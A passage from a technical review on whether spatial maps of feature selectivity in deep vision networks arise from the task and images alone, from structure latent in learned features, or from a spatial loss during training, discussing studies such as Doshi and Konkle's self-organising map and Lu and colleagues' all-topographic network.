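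Brightness alone doesn't explain the result, because the researchers had matched the categories for luminance, contrast, size and position, and the units responded less to scrambled faces than to whole ones. The same random networks also had units selective for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, including the gazania, a flower. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* extends the approach to nine kinds of object, such as beds and monitors.

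Baek and colleagues suggest that images from a category with a simple, consistent layout produce similar patterns of activity even in a random network. With tens of thousands of random units, some will by chance respond strongly to one of those patterns. Faces have such a layout, which would explain why face units are easy to find.

If this is right, it supports the view that the task and the images are enough, because no built-in face mechanism is needed. But it also weakens the case for that view, since finding a few face units in a trained network is not, by itself, evidence that training produced them.

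The untrained network's ability to detect faces is less impressive than it sounds. A separate classifier, trained on labelled examples, told faces from other images using the network's activity. It did almost as well with only the face units as input as it did with the whole layer. But it did about as well with units selective for other categories as with the face units, so the face units were not essential.

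Two of the studies above tried to replicate the finding. Prince and colleagues found that 14.6% of units in one layer of an untrained AlexNet passed their test for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 35.7% after training. The selective units in the untrained network also had a lower average *t* statistic, 6.6 against 13.4. More importantly, the preferences of the untrained units did not carry over to the second set of images. Janini and Cichy got the same result with an untrained ResNet-50.

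Baek and colleagues had also checked for this problem, and reported that their units preferred four new sets of faces to non-face images. The results may differ because they brought in new faces, while the later studies replaced the whole image set, including the categories that faces were compared with. A random unit that responds weakly to the hands, horns, flowers and chairs of the original set could pass Baek and colleagues' test but fail the later ones. The later tests are better for judging a claim about faces in general.

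Baek and colleagues also trained some of their networks. Face selectivity weakened when they trained on ordinary ImageNet and when they trained on a version with recognisable faces removed. It became stronger only when they added their own face images to the training set. So the supply of faces seems to matter for a network that learns a visual task, which limits how far Khosla and Wehbe's deprivation result generalises.

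### Orientation in the first and last layers

Orientation tuning is an older and less disputed example of specialisation. Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) note in *Branch Specialization* that the first layer of a trained vision network usually contains colour detectors and Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small window of weights that alternate between positive and negative in parallel stripes and fade towards the window's border. A unit with this filter responds best to an edge or stripe at one angle, as many V1 neurons do. Networks develop these filters from natural images without any term for edges or angles in the training objective.

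*Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* (Karami, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether later layers lose information about orientation, first in two macaques and then in artificial networks. One would expect them to lose it, because recognising a cup shouldn't depend on the angle of its handle. The monkeys watched gratings at 45 and 135 degrees in a brain scanner, and the researchers trained a classifier to identify the angle from the activity in each area. In the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the ventral pathway, the classifier was right 57% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

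Orientation information was strongest in the parts of IT that responded to faces, bodies and objects alike. The researchers looked for the same pattern in existing ImageNet-trained networks that resemble the primate visual system on standard tests. In the layer just before the output, they measured how much each unit's response differed between the two gratings. The average difference was 0.18 for units that responded to all three categories and 0.14 for units that responded to only one, a statistically significant gap. Units that responded to two categories fell in between.

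Karami and colleagues interpret the broadly responsive units as hubs that collect information from earlier layers. In most of the networks, earlier layers had more influence on these units than on the specialised ones. Four networks, including ResNet-50, showed the reverse. The researchers attribute the reversal to a design in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output.

The difference between 0.18 and 0.14 could reflect stronger responses overall rather than sharper orientation preferences. A unit that responds strongly to everything will tend to have a larger absolute difference between two gratings, even if its preference is no sharper. Dividing by the unit's total response, as the circular variance does, would help to rule this out. "Re-emergence" is also a strong word for these results. In the monkeys, the classifier could read the angle from V1, V2 and V4 as well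 as IT. In the networks, the researchers measured orientation information in only one layer, which shows that the information is present near the end but not that it was ever lost.

Two gratings are too few to draw an orientation map, and the units in these networks have no spatial positions to map. The network results have nothing corresponding to the layout in the monkeys' brains, where the patches that carried orientation information were fewer and larger in the middle areas, V3 and V4, and became small and scattered again in IT.

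### Why specialised units have no reason to be neighbours

Specialisation doesn't lead to a map in an ordinary layer because the training procedure is indifferent to the order of the channels. Let *W* be all the weights of a network, and let *PW* be the same weights after reordering the channels of one layer along with their connections. Since reordering doesn't affect what the network computes, the training loss *L* stays the same:

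L(PW) = L(W).

The random starting weights are equally likely to come in any order. Standard training methods treat all channels alike, so a network that starts as a reordered copy of another is still a reordered copy after every update. Training is therefore exactly as likely to end in the reordered weights *PW* as in *W*, and every arrangement of the learned features across the layer is equally likely.

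Suppose 8 of 64 channels become selective for faces, and a researcher places the channels on an 8-by-8 sheet in the order the software stores them. Of the sheet's 112 pairs of side-by-side units, an average of 112 × (8/64) × (7/63), or about 1.6, will consist of two face units. Better images or a harder task could change the number of face units or make them more selective, but couldn't bring them closer together than chance would. The same argument applies to units that share a window in a locally connected network. This fits the salt-and-pepper layouts that Lu and colleagues found when they used no spatial loss.

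*Emergence of Visual Center-Periphery Spatial Organization in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mohsenzadeh, Mullin and colleagues, 2020) may look like a counterexample. The brain pairs faces with the centre of gaze and scenes with the periphery, and the researchers looked for the same pairing in an AlexNet trained on objects and scenes. At each image position in a layer, they measured how differently the network responded to every pair of 156 images, and compared the results with brain scans of 15 people. Positions near the centre best matched the fusiform gyrus, where the face area lies. In the first layer, positions around the edge best matched the parahippocampal cortex, but by the fifth layer that match had spread across the image.

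The positions in this study are positions in the photograph, and a convolutional network has that layout before it learns anything. Faces tend to be in the middle of photographs, so the middle of the grid carries more information about them. The face and scene channels still have no arrangement relative to each other. Mohsenzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the convolutional architecture prevents them from telling whether the bias comes from the images alone or from what the units learn. They recommend repeating the study in networks with separate weights at each position.

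### Branches, the closest thing to clusters

Similar features do gather in one place when the designer divides a layer into branches. A branch is a group of channels that, for one or more layers, receives no input from the other groups. In the best-known example, AlexNet's designers split its first two layers into two branches to train it efficiently on two graphics processors. After training, one branch of the first layer contained black-and-white Gabor filters and the other contained colour detectors.

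Voss and colleagues report that AlexNet develops the same division each time it is retrained, although nobody assigned colour to either branch. The division also appears in other networks with a split at the start, and when the training images show places instead of objects.

The researchers found even clearer cases in InceptionV1, whose layers mostly have four branches with windows of different sizes. In one layer, all nine detectors that distinguish colour from black and white were in the same branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 channels. Random placement would produce this less than once in 100 million times. In the next layer, all 30 curve-related features were in a branch with 96 of the 480 channels. The evidence is weaker in AlexNet's later layers, which seem to have dozens of small groups of similar units, but the researchers admit that these could be patterns in noise.

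The two InceptionV1 branches also have the largest windows in their layers, at 5 by 5 positions, so perhaps curves need a large window. Voss and colleagues reply that the first branch should then have had curves as well, and the second should have had colour detectors. The two layers contain fairly similar features, but each branch specialised in only one of these types.

Their explanation is a feedback loop. If the first layer of a branch happens to contain slightly more colour detectors, the second layer of that branch can more easily build colour features. Training then makes colour detectors more useful in the first layer, and the initial difference grows.

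*What Matters in Branch Specialization?*, a 2021 workshop submission, supports the idea that branches specialise even without a difference in design. The researchers trained small networks on images of striped patches. One network, trained to report the angle and average colour of the stripes, had a convolutional branch and a fully connected branch, in which every unit receives input from the whole image. In all ten training runs, the convolutional branch specialised in angle and the fully connected branch in colour. The researchers had predicted this because finding an angle requires local edge detectors and averaging a colour doesn't.

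They then gave a network two identical convolutional branches and had it estimate angle and size. The branches still specialised, though less completely. The average error on the angle task was 0.008 with both branches working and 0.34 with neither. One branch alone had an error of 0.05 and the other 0.27, so most of the ability to estimate angle was in one branch.

Switching between tasks every ten epochs spread them more evenly over the two branches. The researchers suggest that this could explain why some brain regions serve many functions. However, the intact network's error on the angle task was also more than ten times higher than when the tasks alternated every epoch (0.084 compared with 0.0065), so the reduced specialisation may partly reflect poorer learning.

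Later layers of InceptionV1 were harder to study because many of their units are polysemantic. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) therefore studied features instead of units. His sparse autoencoders keep the 32 most active features and set the others to zero, instead of using the usual penalty on activity. He trained each one on a whole layer and then measured how much of each feature lay in each branch. In most of the layers he studied, the 5-by-5 branch was associated with animals, including their poses, body parts and specific dog breeds. Colour features were concentrated in a branch with 1-by-1 windows.

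The concentration is only partial. In one layer, the animal features had 40% to 60% of their length (norm) in the 5-by-5 branch. Whether that is a lot depends on how he calculated it. The branch has 64 of the layer's 528 channels, so a feature spread evenly over the layer would have 12% of its squared length there. If his figures are ratios of plain lengths, the even-spread value is instead about 35%, the square root of 12%, and 40% is barely above it. He also supports the specialisation mainly with examples and doesn't classify every feature, so his results are only suggestive.

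Branches make a difference because they limit how channels can be reordered. Swapping two channels within a branch doesn't affect what the network computes, but moving a channel to another branch does, because it changes which units the channel can connect to. Training can therefore favour solutions with all the colour detectors in one branch, though if the branches are identical, chance determines which branch that is.

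Voss and colleagues found signs of the same grouping in networks without a split. To see which units connect to which, they applied singular value decomposition, a method for finding the main patterns in a table of numbers, to the absolute weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1. The strongest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the next seemed to separate coarse detail from fine. They then trained a network with four branches at the start, and the branches divided roughly by both colour and fineness of detail. The task and the images thus produce groups of closely connected units, and a split puts each group in its own branch.

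However, the architecture determines where features can group together, because a designer sets the number of branches and their boundaries. Inside a branch the channels are still in random order, so with two branches, position only tells us whether two channels are on the same side or on different sides. An orientation map needs more than this, because preferred angle changes gradually with distance. Someone could approximate such a map by dividing a layer into many small branches and letting each exchange more information with nearby branches than with distant ones. That may be a reasonable description of the cortex, where long connections take more resources. But it would add a rule about distance, while this view holds that the task and the images are enough.

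## The view that the map is latent in what the network has learned

The order of the channels in a layer is arbitrary, but the similarity between images is not. If *x* and *y* are the lists of numbers that a layer produces for two photographs, and *P* reorders the channels, then

‖Px − Py‖ = ‖x − y‖.

The distance between a network's responses to two photographs does not depend on the order of its units. A trained network can therefore place a cat close to a dog and far from a street, even though its units have no spatial layout.

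Doshi and Konkle mapped this structure onto a two-dimensional sheet. On their account, faces get a region because faces resemble each other in the features the network uses to tell all kinds of objects apart. In the rival theory, each region is a module with its own mechanism and no particular relation to the cortex around it.

### Kohonen's algorithm

The usual way to fit such a sheet is the self-organising map, which Kohonen (1982), in *Self-organized formation of topologically correct feature maps*, introduced. Each unit has a fixed position on a grid and an adjustable list of numbers, its tuning. The tuning has as many entries as the input, so both are points in the same space. Training goes as follows:

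1. Take an input and find the unit whose tuning is closest to it, called the best-matching unit.
2. Move that unit's tuning towards the input. Move its neighbours on the grid too, by a smaller fraction the further away they are.
3. Repeat with other inputs, gradually shrinking the neighbourhood and the size of the steps.

In a common version, the update for unit *i* is

m(i) ← m(i) + α · exp(−d²/2σ²) · (x − m(i)),

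where m(i) is the unit's tuning, *x* is the input, *d* is the unit's distance on the grid from the best-matching unit, α is the learning rate and σ is the radius of the neighbourhood.

Suppose three units in a row have the tunings (8, 2), (4, 4) and (2, 8), where the first number stands for fur and the second for straight edges. A picture of a cat comes in as (10, 0). The first unit is closest, so with α = 0.5 and σ = 1, it moves halfway to the input, to (9, 1). The middle unit moves 30% of the way, to about (5.8, 2.8), and the last moves 7%, to about (2.5, 7.5).

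The middle unit moved because of its position on the grid. Over many inputs, neighbouring units keep moving towards the same inputs and become similar. The wide neighbourhood at the start orders the whole sheet, and narrowing it later lets units develop finer differences. With σ = 0.5, the middle unit would have moved only 7% of the way. *Essentials of the self-organizing map* (Kohonen, 2013) warns against letting σ reach zero, because the process can then no longer order the units.

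He credits earlier models, including one by Christoph von der Malsburg from 1973, with showing that ordered maps can arise from the input. Those maps consisted of small patches with random jumps between them, whereas his algorithm could order the whole sheet.

### Orientation maps as flattened feature spaces

Researchers soon used the algorithm to explain orientation maps. V1 is a flat surface that must represent several properties of an edge at once. Obermayer, Ritter and Schulten (1990), in *Development and Spatial Structure of Cortical Feature Maps*, treat this as a problem of reducing many dimensions to two while keeping similar features close together.

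Obermayer, Schulten and Blasdel, in *A Neural Network Model for the Formation of Brain Maps Compared with Experimental Data*, then compared such a map with optical images of V1 in four macaques. Their inputs had five dimensions: two for position in the visual field, two for the preferred angle and the strength of that preference, and one for which eye has more influence. On a grid of 512 by 512 units, the algorithm produced pinwheels and alternating bands for the left and right eye. As in the monkeys, pinwheels tended to lie in the middle of the bands, and lines of equal orientation mostly crossed the bands at nearly right angles. The researchers attribute this to geometry, since a sheet that preserves similarity must change slowly in one feature where it changes quickly in another.

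The modellers supplied the features themselves, orientation included, so this result explains only the layout. Even that explanation has a serious problem. In *Coverage, continuity, and visual cortical architecture*, Wolfgang Keil and Fred Wolf studied the elastic net, a related model that minimises

F = σ²C + R,

where *C* is high if the sheet leaves some combinations of position and angle poorly covered, and *R* is high if neighbouring points differ. They calculated the best layouts for the settings in earlier studies and found either stripes without pinwheels or regular square arrays of pinwheels. Real maps never repeat exactly. The model's best layouts matched real ones only in an extreme setting with very long-range interactions.

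Keil and Wolf add that many different rules can produce unfinished maps that look the same. A simulated map that resembles V1 is therefore weak evidence for the rule that produced it, especially if the simulation stopped before reaching its best layout.

### A map of objects from AlexNet

Doshi and Konkle used features that a network had learned instead of choosing them by hand. They ran 50,000 photographs through a copy of AlexNet trained with category labels. They then used the activity of the last layer before the output, 4,096 numbers per photograph, as the input for their map of 400 units. That is 125 photographs per unit, more than the 50 or so that Kohonen suggests as a rule of thumb.

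Doshi and Konkle began with the sheet lying flat along the first two principal components, the two directions in which the activity varied most. Training ran through the photographs 100 times. The learning rate started at 0.3 and the radius at 10 units, half the width of the sheet, and both shrank over time.

The researchers computed each map unit's response to a new picture by multiplying the picture's 4,096 numbers by the unit's tuning and adding up the products. This let them test the map with pictures that neuroscientists had already shown to people in brain scanners.

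The first set had 120 pictures of animals and 120 of inanimate objects, with equal numbers of things that are big and small in real life. Preferences changed from animals to objects along one side of the sheet, and from small things to big things along the other. Both divisions extended over the whole sheet.

The network's preferences were laid out similarly when Doshi and Konkle used distorted pictures, which keep the texture and rough form of the originals but show objects people can't identify. Preferences for animals versus objects across the sheet correlated at 0.93 between the original and distorted pictures, and preferences for big versus small correlated at 0.85. Human visual cortex also keeps its large-scale layout with these pictures, so the division between animals and objects may rest largely on texture and shape.

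The researchers next calculated d-prime for eight categories of grey pictures, with buildings standing in for scenes. Face-selective units clustered in one part of the sheet and scene-selective units in another. The most face-selective unit responded more to every face than to any other picture, and the most scene-selective unit did the same for buildings. Both units showed the same selectivity on a second set of 400 colour pictures.

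In the brain, face areas lie within cortex that prefers animals, and scene areas within cortex that prefers objects. To look for this pattern, Doshi and Konkle ranked all 400 units by face selectivity and measured how strongly the animal-preferring units were concentrated at the top. A score of 0.5 means no relation and 1 means complete separation. For faces and animals, the score was 0.88 with the first set of pictures and 0.73 with the second. For scenes and objects, it was 0.75 and 0.65.

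These scores show that units selective for faces also tend to prefer animals, which is unsurprising because animals have faces. They don't measure layout. Scattering the 400 units at random over the sheet wouldn't change the scores, because each unit would keep both of its preferences. The evidence about layout comes from the maps, which the researchers compared with brain maps by eye.

The sheet's map differs from the brain's. In people, the division by size runs in the same direction across the cortex as the division between animals and objects, creating three zones: big objects, animals of any size, and small objects. On the sheet, the two divisions run at right angles and create four zones, with big and small animals apart. The sheet also has a cluster for cars, which the brain lacks, and no clear cluster for bodies. When the researchers left faces out of the comparison, body-selective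 units appeared exactly where the face units were.

Two other groups that fitted maps to a trained AlexNet did report body regions. They used different layers and methods of analysis, so the missing body region may be partly due to the choice of layer and analysis.

Doshi and Konkle got similar maps when they used two to three times as many units. A version of AlexNet trained on Ecoset, a photograph collection with fewer animal categories, came slightly closer to the brain's three zones but still had no body region. Versions trained without labels had similar maps, though the patterns were less clear. The layout therefore depends somewhat on the training photographs but not on category labels.

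### Maps as pictures of a trained network

The same idea is useful for visualizing a network. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022) wanted an equivalent of the coloured scalp maps that doctors and neuroscientists make from electrical recordings of the brain. They give positions to the network's own units, or to whole channels in a convolutional layer, whereas Doshi and Konkle's sheet consists of 400 new units.

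They first average each unit's activity over a group of inputs, such as one class of images, and subtract its average over all groups. They then place units with similar profiles across the groups near each other. In the picture for each group, units that are more active than average are red and those that are less active are blue.

Krug and colleagues compared 11 ways of arranging the units, using small networks trained on handwritten digits. The self-organising map split some sets of units that were active together into several regions, because nothing in the algorithm prevents distant positions from being alike. Two separate clusters on such a map may therefore contain the same kind of unit. Another popular method, t-SNE, left gaps between units, and colouring in the gaps made the active region look larger than it was. Arranging units by similarity with a method called UMAP and then spreading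 them out evenly gave the best results.

In one demonstration, Krug and colleagues relabelled 90% of the T-shirts in a set of test images as trousers. The activity picture for the "trousers" that the network seemed to misclassify closely resembled the one for T-shirts, which exposed the false labels. In another, they ran photographs of people from seven racial groups through VGG16, a widely used image network. The resulting activity pictures were easier to tell apart than those for seven random groups. The researchers treat this as a reason to test systems built on VGG16 for racial bias, though a difference in activity doesn't prove that such a system will be biased.

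They also followed a digit network through one epoch of 1,875 small batches of training images. Shapes began to appear after about 20 batches and changed little after about 500. However, they applied the finished network's layout to all the earlier stages. That alone would tend to make the early pictures look less orderly, so the sequence shows activity approaching its final pattern rather than a map forming.

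*Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps* (2023) uses Kohonen's algorithm to locate concepts in a network's layers. Krug and colleagues point out that a person still has to interpret such a map by working out what each region does.

### What a map made after training can show

Fitting a map to a trained network such as AlexNet doesn't change the network's features or answers. Deb and colleagues object that such maps therefore can't bring the benefits they expect from topography, such as greater efficiency and lower effective dimensionality (activity that uses fewer independent directions). This is a good reason not to rely on these maps to improve a network, but it matters less for explaining where maps come from. Swindale and Goodhill (2022) raise the possibility in *Cortical Maps* that the brain's maps may not have a function either.

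A bigger difficulty is that the algorithm will probably form a cluster for any category whose pictures produce similar activity, so finding some clusters is weak evidence for the view. The useful evidence is which clusters appear and how they are arranged.

As controls, Doshi and Konkle ran the same algorithm on the activity of an untrained AlexNet and on raw pixels. Neither map had the large zones for animals and objects or for big and small things, so the zones depend on what the network learned. Kohonen gives a reason to expect the failure with pixels, which is that changes in position, size or lighting alter an image so much that comparing pixels directly makes little sense. The algorithm also doesn't produce an orderly map from every input. *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* reports orderly maps for vision, touch and hearing, and contrasts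 them with disordered ones.

Counting the clusters makes the match with the brain less convincing. Three of the eight categories in the grey pictures (faces, bodies and buildings) correspond to well-known brain areas. The sheet had clear clusters for two of these, plus the one for cars and a weaker one for cats.

The starting position may also explain part of the large-scale arrangement. Doshi and Konkle cite earlier studies that linked animacy and real-world size to the leading principal components of networks like AlexNet. Because their sheet started out along the first two components, it may have had animals at one end and big things on one side before the first update. That would fit the claim that the structure is already in the network, but the algorithm would then have contributed little to this part of the result. Training the map from random tunings would show how much the algorithm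 contributes.

A single sheet also doesn't easily explain the repeats in real cortex. *Mapping object space dimensions* describes a proposed map in macaques with two axes, from animate to inanimate and from stubby to spiky, which occurs three times along the ventral pathway. Humans have duplicate selective regions on the underside and the side of the brain. Two axes may also be too few. *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe* finds that the four zones defined by these axes can't account for gaps between stripes of animal-preferring cortex.

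Doshi and Konkle accept that their model doesn't explain how the cortex develops. They claim that image statistics are sufficient, since a face region appears even though neither AlexNet nor Kohonen's algorithm has a special rule for faces. Their argument is stronger because the map leaves the network unchanged, so the spatial rule can't have created the features. They also trace one of the mismatches with the brain to the network, whose activity already separates big animals from small ones before the map is fitted. Different training might therefore bring the layout closer to the brain's.

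This is a good reply to anyone who infers a special face mechanism from the existence of a face area, but it doesn't rule such a mechanism out. Supporters of innate specialisation also point out that people blind from birth have some of the same regions in the same places, which the statistics of visual experience can't explain.

The latent view also requires the brain to have some equivalent of the neighbourhood rule. Kohonen reports that attempts to build this rule from neurons alone have failed. He thinks the most likely equivalent is a chemical that spreads from active cells and controls how easily nearby connections change.

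## The view that maps need a spatial pressure during learning

Doshi and Konkle apply a neighbourhood rule only after their network has finished learning. The third view is that the rule has to act earlier, pushing nearby units to be similar while the network is still learning what to detect. The case for this view rests on a mathematical argument that a task can't put units in order, and on experiments in which researchers trained the same network with and without a spatial loss.

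### Why the task leaves units in random order

Training on a task alone is equally likely to leave a layer's features in any order, because the order doesn't affect what the network computes. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) shows that a network with hidden layers of n₁, n₂, … units has at least n₁! × n₂! × … equivalent orderings. Two layers of ten units allow about 13 trillion. In a convolutional layer, the count applies to channels but not to the weights inside a detector's window, because rearranging those weights produces a different detector.

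Yi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exchangeability in Neural Network Architectures and its Application to Dynamic Pruning*, prove that training favours none of these orderings. The proof assumes that every unit's starting weights are chosen in the same way, as they are in the usual methods. One unit's role can still depend on another's. For example, a unit may come to detect faces partly because another already detects cars.

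According to *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (Piven, Eitan and colleagues, 2026), the result holds for stochastic gradient descent and Adam, the training methods that most people use, provided that the loss and the stopping rule don't depend on the order of units. The paper adds that the symmetry is a property of the distribution of trained networks, and that a finite collection of networks need not show it. A few neighbouring units in one network may be similar by chance, but a smooth map that appears with every seed needs another cause.

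Pooling weakens the symmetry in a locally connected network, where units could otherwise be swapped independently at each image position. A typical max-pooling step keeps only the strongest response of each channel within a block of four adjacent positions. Swapping two channels at just one of those positions would change which responses are compared and could change the output, so the swap has to be made at all four positions together. Training might then make a channel's four units in a block similar, since pooling is most useful when it combines copies of one detector.

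Even so, pooling doesn't push neighbouring units on the sheet towards similar preferences. If a layer with 64 channels is unfolded into 8-by-8 tiles, units of the same channel at adjacent image positions lie eight units apart. The units between them belong to other channels, whose order is still arbitrary. Pooling could therefore produce a pattern that repeats from tile to tile, but it wouldn't make preferences change gradually within a tile.

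A spatial loss removes the symmetry, because swapping two units changes which units are next to each other. Fitting a self-organising map to a finished network also does this. The symmetry argument therefore counts against the view that the task and the images are enough to produce maps, but it doesn't show whether the spatial rule must act during learning or can be applied afterwards.

### The all-topographic network

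Lu and colleagues built an all-topographic neural network (All-TNN) to test what a spatial rule does during learning. It has six locally connected layers, each with its own sheet, and a final layer that gives a score for each of Ecoset's 565 categories. Max pooling follows the first, third and fifth layers. They trained the network on 1.5 million photographs at 150 by 150 pixels.

Training minimises

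L = L(task) + α · L(spatial).

The spatial part is

L(spatial) = Σ (1/N) Σ ½ [D(w(i, j), w(i+1, j)) + D(w(i, j), w(i, j+1))],

where w(i, j) is the list of weights of the unit at row *i* and column *j*, *D* is the cosine distance and *N* is the number of units in the layer. The inner sum runs over the units of a layer and the outer sum over the six layers. Each unit is compared only with the unit below it and the unit to its right, since the other two comparisons come up when those neighbours take their turn. As a check, Lu and colleagues also trained a version that compares all eight neighbours. Its accuracy and layout were similar, and its maps were smoother.

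The spatial loss would be zero if every unit on a sheet had identical weights, but such a network could recognise very little. The task loss favours varied weights, because telling 565 categories apart requires many different detectors. In a 2023 preprint of the study, Lu and colleagues describe the outcome as a trade-off between varied detectors and similar neighbours, with α setting the balance.

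They trained five All-TNNs at each of three strengths of the spatial loss (α = 1, 10 and 100), along with five locally connected and five convolutional networks as controls. All had the same number of layers and units, the same window sizes and the same training images. The locally connected networks are the more important control because they differ from All-TNNs only in having α = 0, so the spatial loss is responsible for any difference between the two types.

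The loss lowered accuracy only slightly. All-TNNs classified about 35% of test images correctly with α = 1 and 36% with the two higher values, compared with 37% for the locally connected networks and 43% for the convolutional ones. A constraint of this kind can help by stopping a network from memorising its training images, but Lu and colleagues suggest that this one may not have helped because it is symmetric. It pulls a useful unit towards a poor neighbour as strongly as it pulls the poor unit towards the useful one, which may make poor units harder to improve.

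### Maps with and without the loss

The first layer of the All-TNNs developed smooth orientation maps with pinwheels. The locally connected networks developed salt-and-pepper maps, and the convolutional ones showed the same pattern repeated across the sheet. In the last layer, units selective for faces, places and tools formed clusters in the All-TNNs but were scattered in the locally connected networks. Both the orientation and category clusters grew as α increased. The results were consistent across all five seeds.

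The doubts about the study's d-prime formula apply here too, so some of the "face" clusters may be mislabelled. But mislabelling can't easily explain why the locally connected networks had no clusters when other networks did, because the researchers labelled units in the same way in every network.

The locally connected networks learned from the same photographs, in which nearby pixels tend to be similar, and had three pooling steps. Neither the similarity between nearby pixels nor the pooling produced a smooth map, as expected from the permutation argument. *TDSNNs* (2025) reports a similar contrast in spiking networks, whose units communicate through brief pulses. The version trained with a spatial loss had smoother maps of unit preferences.

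Lu and colleagues also tracked the maps during training. The network had no map at the start, but one appeared within the first few epochs and then changed little while accuracy kept rising. The researchers compare this with the visual cortex of infants, where the large-scale layout matures early and may provide a scaffold for later learning.

The loss could also explain why the maps appear early. Making neighbours similar is much simpler than recognising 565 categories, so the network may learn to do it first. Once a unit resembles its neighbours, changing that unit alone raises the spatial loss, which would tend to hold the map in place. The timing in infants could have a different cause.

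To test whether the maps depend on category labels, the researchers trained five more All-TNNs with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that, like Barlow Twins, compares altered versions of each photograph. They then froze each network and trained only a final layer to name the categories. The orientation maps and category clusters were much like those of the networks trained with labels.

Accuracy rose to 41%, compared with 36% for the labelled networks with the same α. That doesn't necessarily mean networks learn better without labels here, because SimCLR requires much stronger alterations to the images. Some of its crops kept only 8% of the image, whereas those used for the labelled networks kept at least a third.

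### Where the detail goes

In the All-TNN orientation maps, preferred angles are more mixed near the centre than at the edges. Local entropy, which measures this mixing within a small window, falls with distance from the centre, and it falls more steeply when α is higher. In the controls, local entropy is high everywhere. The design doesn't distinguish the centre from the edges, since the loss treats opposite edges of the sheet as neighbours. Lu and colleagues suspected that the training photographs were the cause, because the most useful information for naming an object tends to be in the middle of the image.

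When an All-TNN was trained on images shifted 30 pixels down and to the right, with blank pixels filling the gap, the region of varied detectors moved in the same direction. The location of these detectors therefore depends on where the information is in the training images.

The blank strips make this test easier to pass because they contain no information. The units there have almost nothing to learn from the task, so the spatial loss can make them uniform. A harder test would use complete scenes in which the main object is away from the centre.

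The researchers then tested whether the network needed its uniform regions. They switched off a quarter of the first-layer units, either those in the most varied regions or those in the most uniform ones, and measured accuracy again.

| Network | Intact | Without the most varied quarter | Without the most uniform quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally connected (α = 0) | 37.0% | 32.1% | 25.7% |
| All-TNN, α = 1 | 34.5% | 21.1% | 30.5% |
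| All-TNN, α = 10 | 35.9% | 10.2% | 29.1% |
| All-TNN, α = 100 | 35.7% | 10.1% | 24.5% |

With α = 10, removing the uniform quarter of units lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points, while removing the varied quarter lowered it by about 26. Similarly, the accuracy of the network trained on shifted images fell from 25% to 22% without the uniform units and to 3.5% without the varied ones. In the locally connected networks, removing the uniform units lowered accuracy more than removing the varied ones, so low entropy did not indicate which units mattered less.

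Lu and colleagues conclude that the uniform regions are largely redundant. They compare the network left after the removal to cortical magnification, in which V1 devotes more neurons to each degree of the visual field near the centre of gaze. The comparison is loose because every part of the image starts with the same number of units, and the researchers created the difference by removing some.

Redundancy also may not fully explain the result. The varied units of an All-TNN lie together in the part of the sheet that covers the middle of the image, so switching them off removes nearly all of the network's information about that area. In a locally connected network, entropy hardly changes from place to place, so the same procedure does not remove one particular region. Switching off the same positions in both types of network would separate the effect of uniform detectors from the effect of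 location.

The last column of the table shows that the drop in performance from removing the uniform regions grew from 4 points with α = 1 to 11 points with α = 100. This is unexpected, because a stronger spatial loss should produce more redundant units, which should make those regions easier to remove.

### Energy use

If maps don't improve accuracy, they may have some other benefit. Lu and colleagues estimated how much energy each network would need if it consisted of biological neurons, using

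E = ⅔ Σ |w||x| + ⅓ Σ |a|,

where *w* stands for a unit's weights, *x* for its inputs and *a* for its output. The first term represents the cost of passing signals between neurons and the second the cost of firing.

After 35 epochs, the convolutional networks used about ten times as much energy as the locally connected ones. All-TNNs used about 5% less energy than the locally connected networks with α = 1, 36% less with α = 10 and 63% less with α = 100. The All-TNNs concentrated their activity on the middle of the image, but the one trained on shifted images concentrated it on the shifted region.

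These savings are different from the ones neuroscientists usually mean when they explain maps by short wiring. The formula measures only the size of the weights and the activity, so the length of a connection on the sheet makes no difference.

The size of the activity can also change without affecting what the network computes. In these networks, a normalisation step after each layer rescales its activity to a standard size. Halving all of a layer's weights and biases would halve its measured energy, but the normalisation would almost completely cancel the effect on later layers. Part of the energy difference between networks could therefore come from smaller weights rather than more efficient image processing. Measuring energy after setting all the weights to a common scale would show how much of the saving remains.

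### Match to human behaviour

People recognise some objects more easily in the places where they usually see them. Lu and colleagues measured these biases in 30 people, who saw pictures from 16 categories, including bears, kites and laptops. Each object appeared for 40 milliseconds in one of 25 positions on a grid, followed by a patterned image that cut short visual processing. The participants then chose a name from a list of the 16 categories. An accuracy map for each category showed how often people were right at each position.

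The researchers made the same maps for the networks and correlated them with the human ones. The correlation was 0.10 for the convolutional networks, 0.24 for the locally connected networks, and 0.31 for the All-TNNs with α = 10 and 0.33 with α = 100. The maps from two halves of the human group correlated at an estimated 0.87, so all the networks were far below the best possible score. A topographic network by Margalit and colleagues, which keeps weight sharing, scored 0.09 when trained with labels. Lu and colleagues treat that comparison with caution because the network had a different architecture and different training images.

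Giving up weight sharing accounted for about two thirds of the improvement from the convolutional networks to the All-TNNs with α = 10, since the locally connected networks improved by that much without any map. This is unsurprising, because a network that applies the same detectors everywhere has little opportunity to become better at recognising kites near the top of an image than elsewhere.

The spatial loss mattered more on a second measure, which compares how the accuracy maps differ between categories and so isn't affected by a general tendency to do better in the centre. The convolutional networks scored 0.02, the locally connected ones 0.08, and the All-TNNs 0.07, 0.19 and 0.15 in order of increasing α. The human estimate was 0.67. Compared with the locally connected networks, a moderate spatial loss more than doubled the match to people, while a weak one made no clear difference.

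The self-supervised All-TNNs had maps similar to those of the All-TNNs trained with labels but scored −0.01 on the second measure, so a smooth map doesn't guarantee human-like biases for particular objects. Lu and colleagues suggest that SimCLR's strong cropping may destroy information about where each kind of object usually appears. They also point out that the network learns categories only after its other weights are frozen.

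### The same comparison in a large pretrained model

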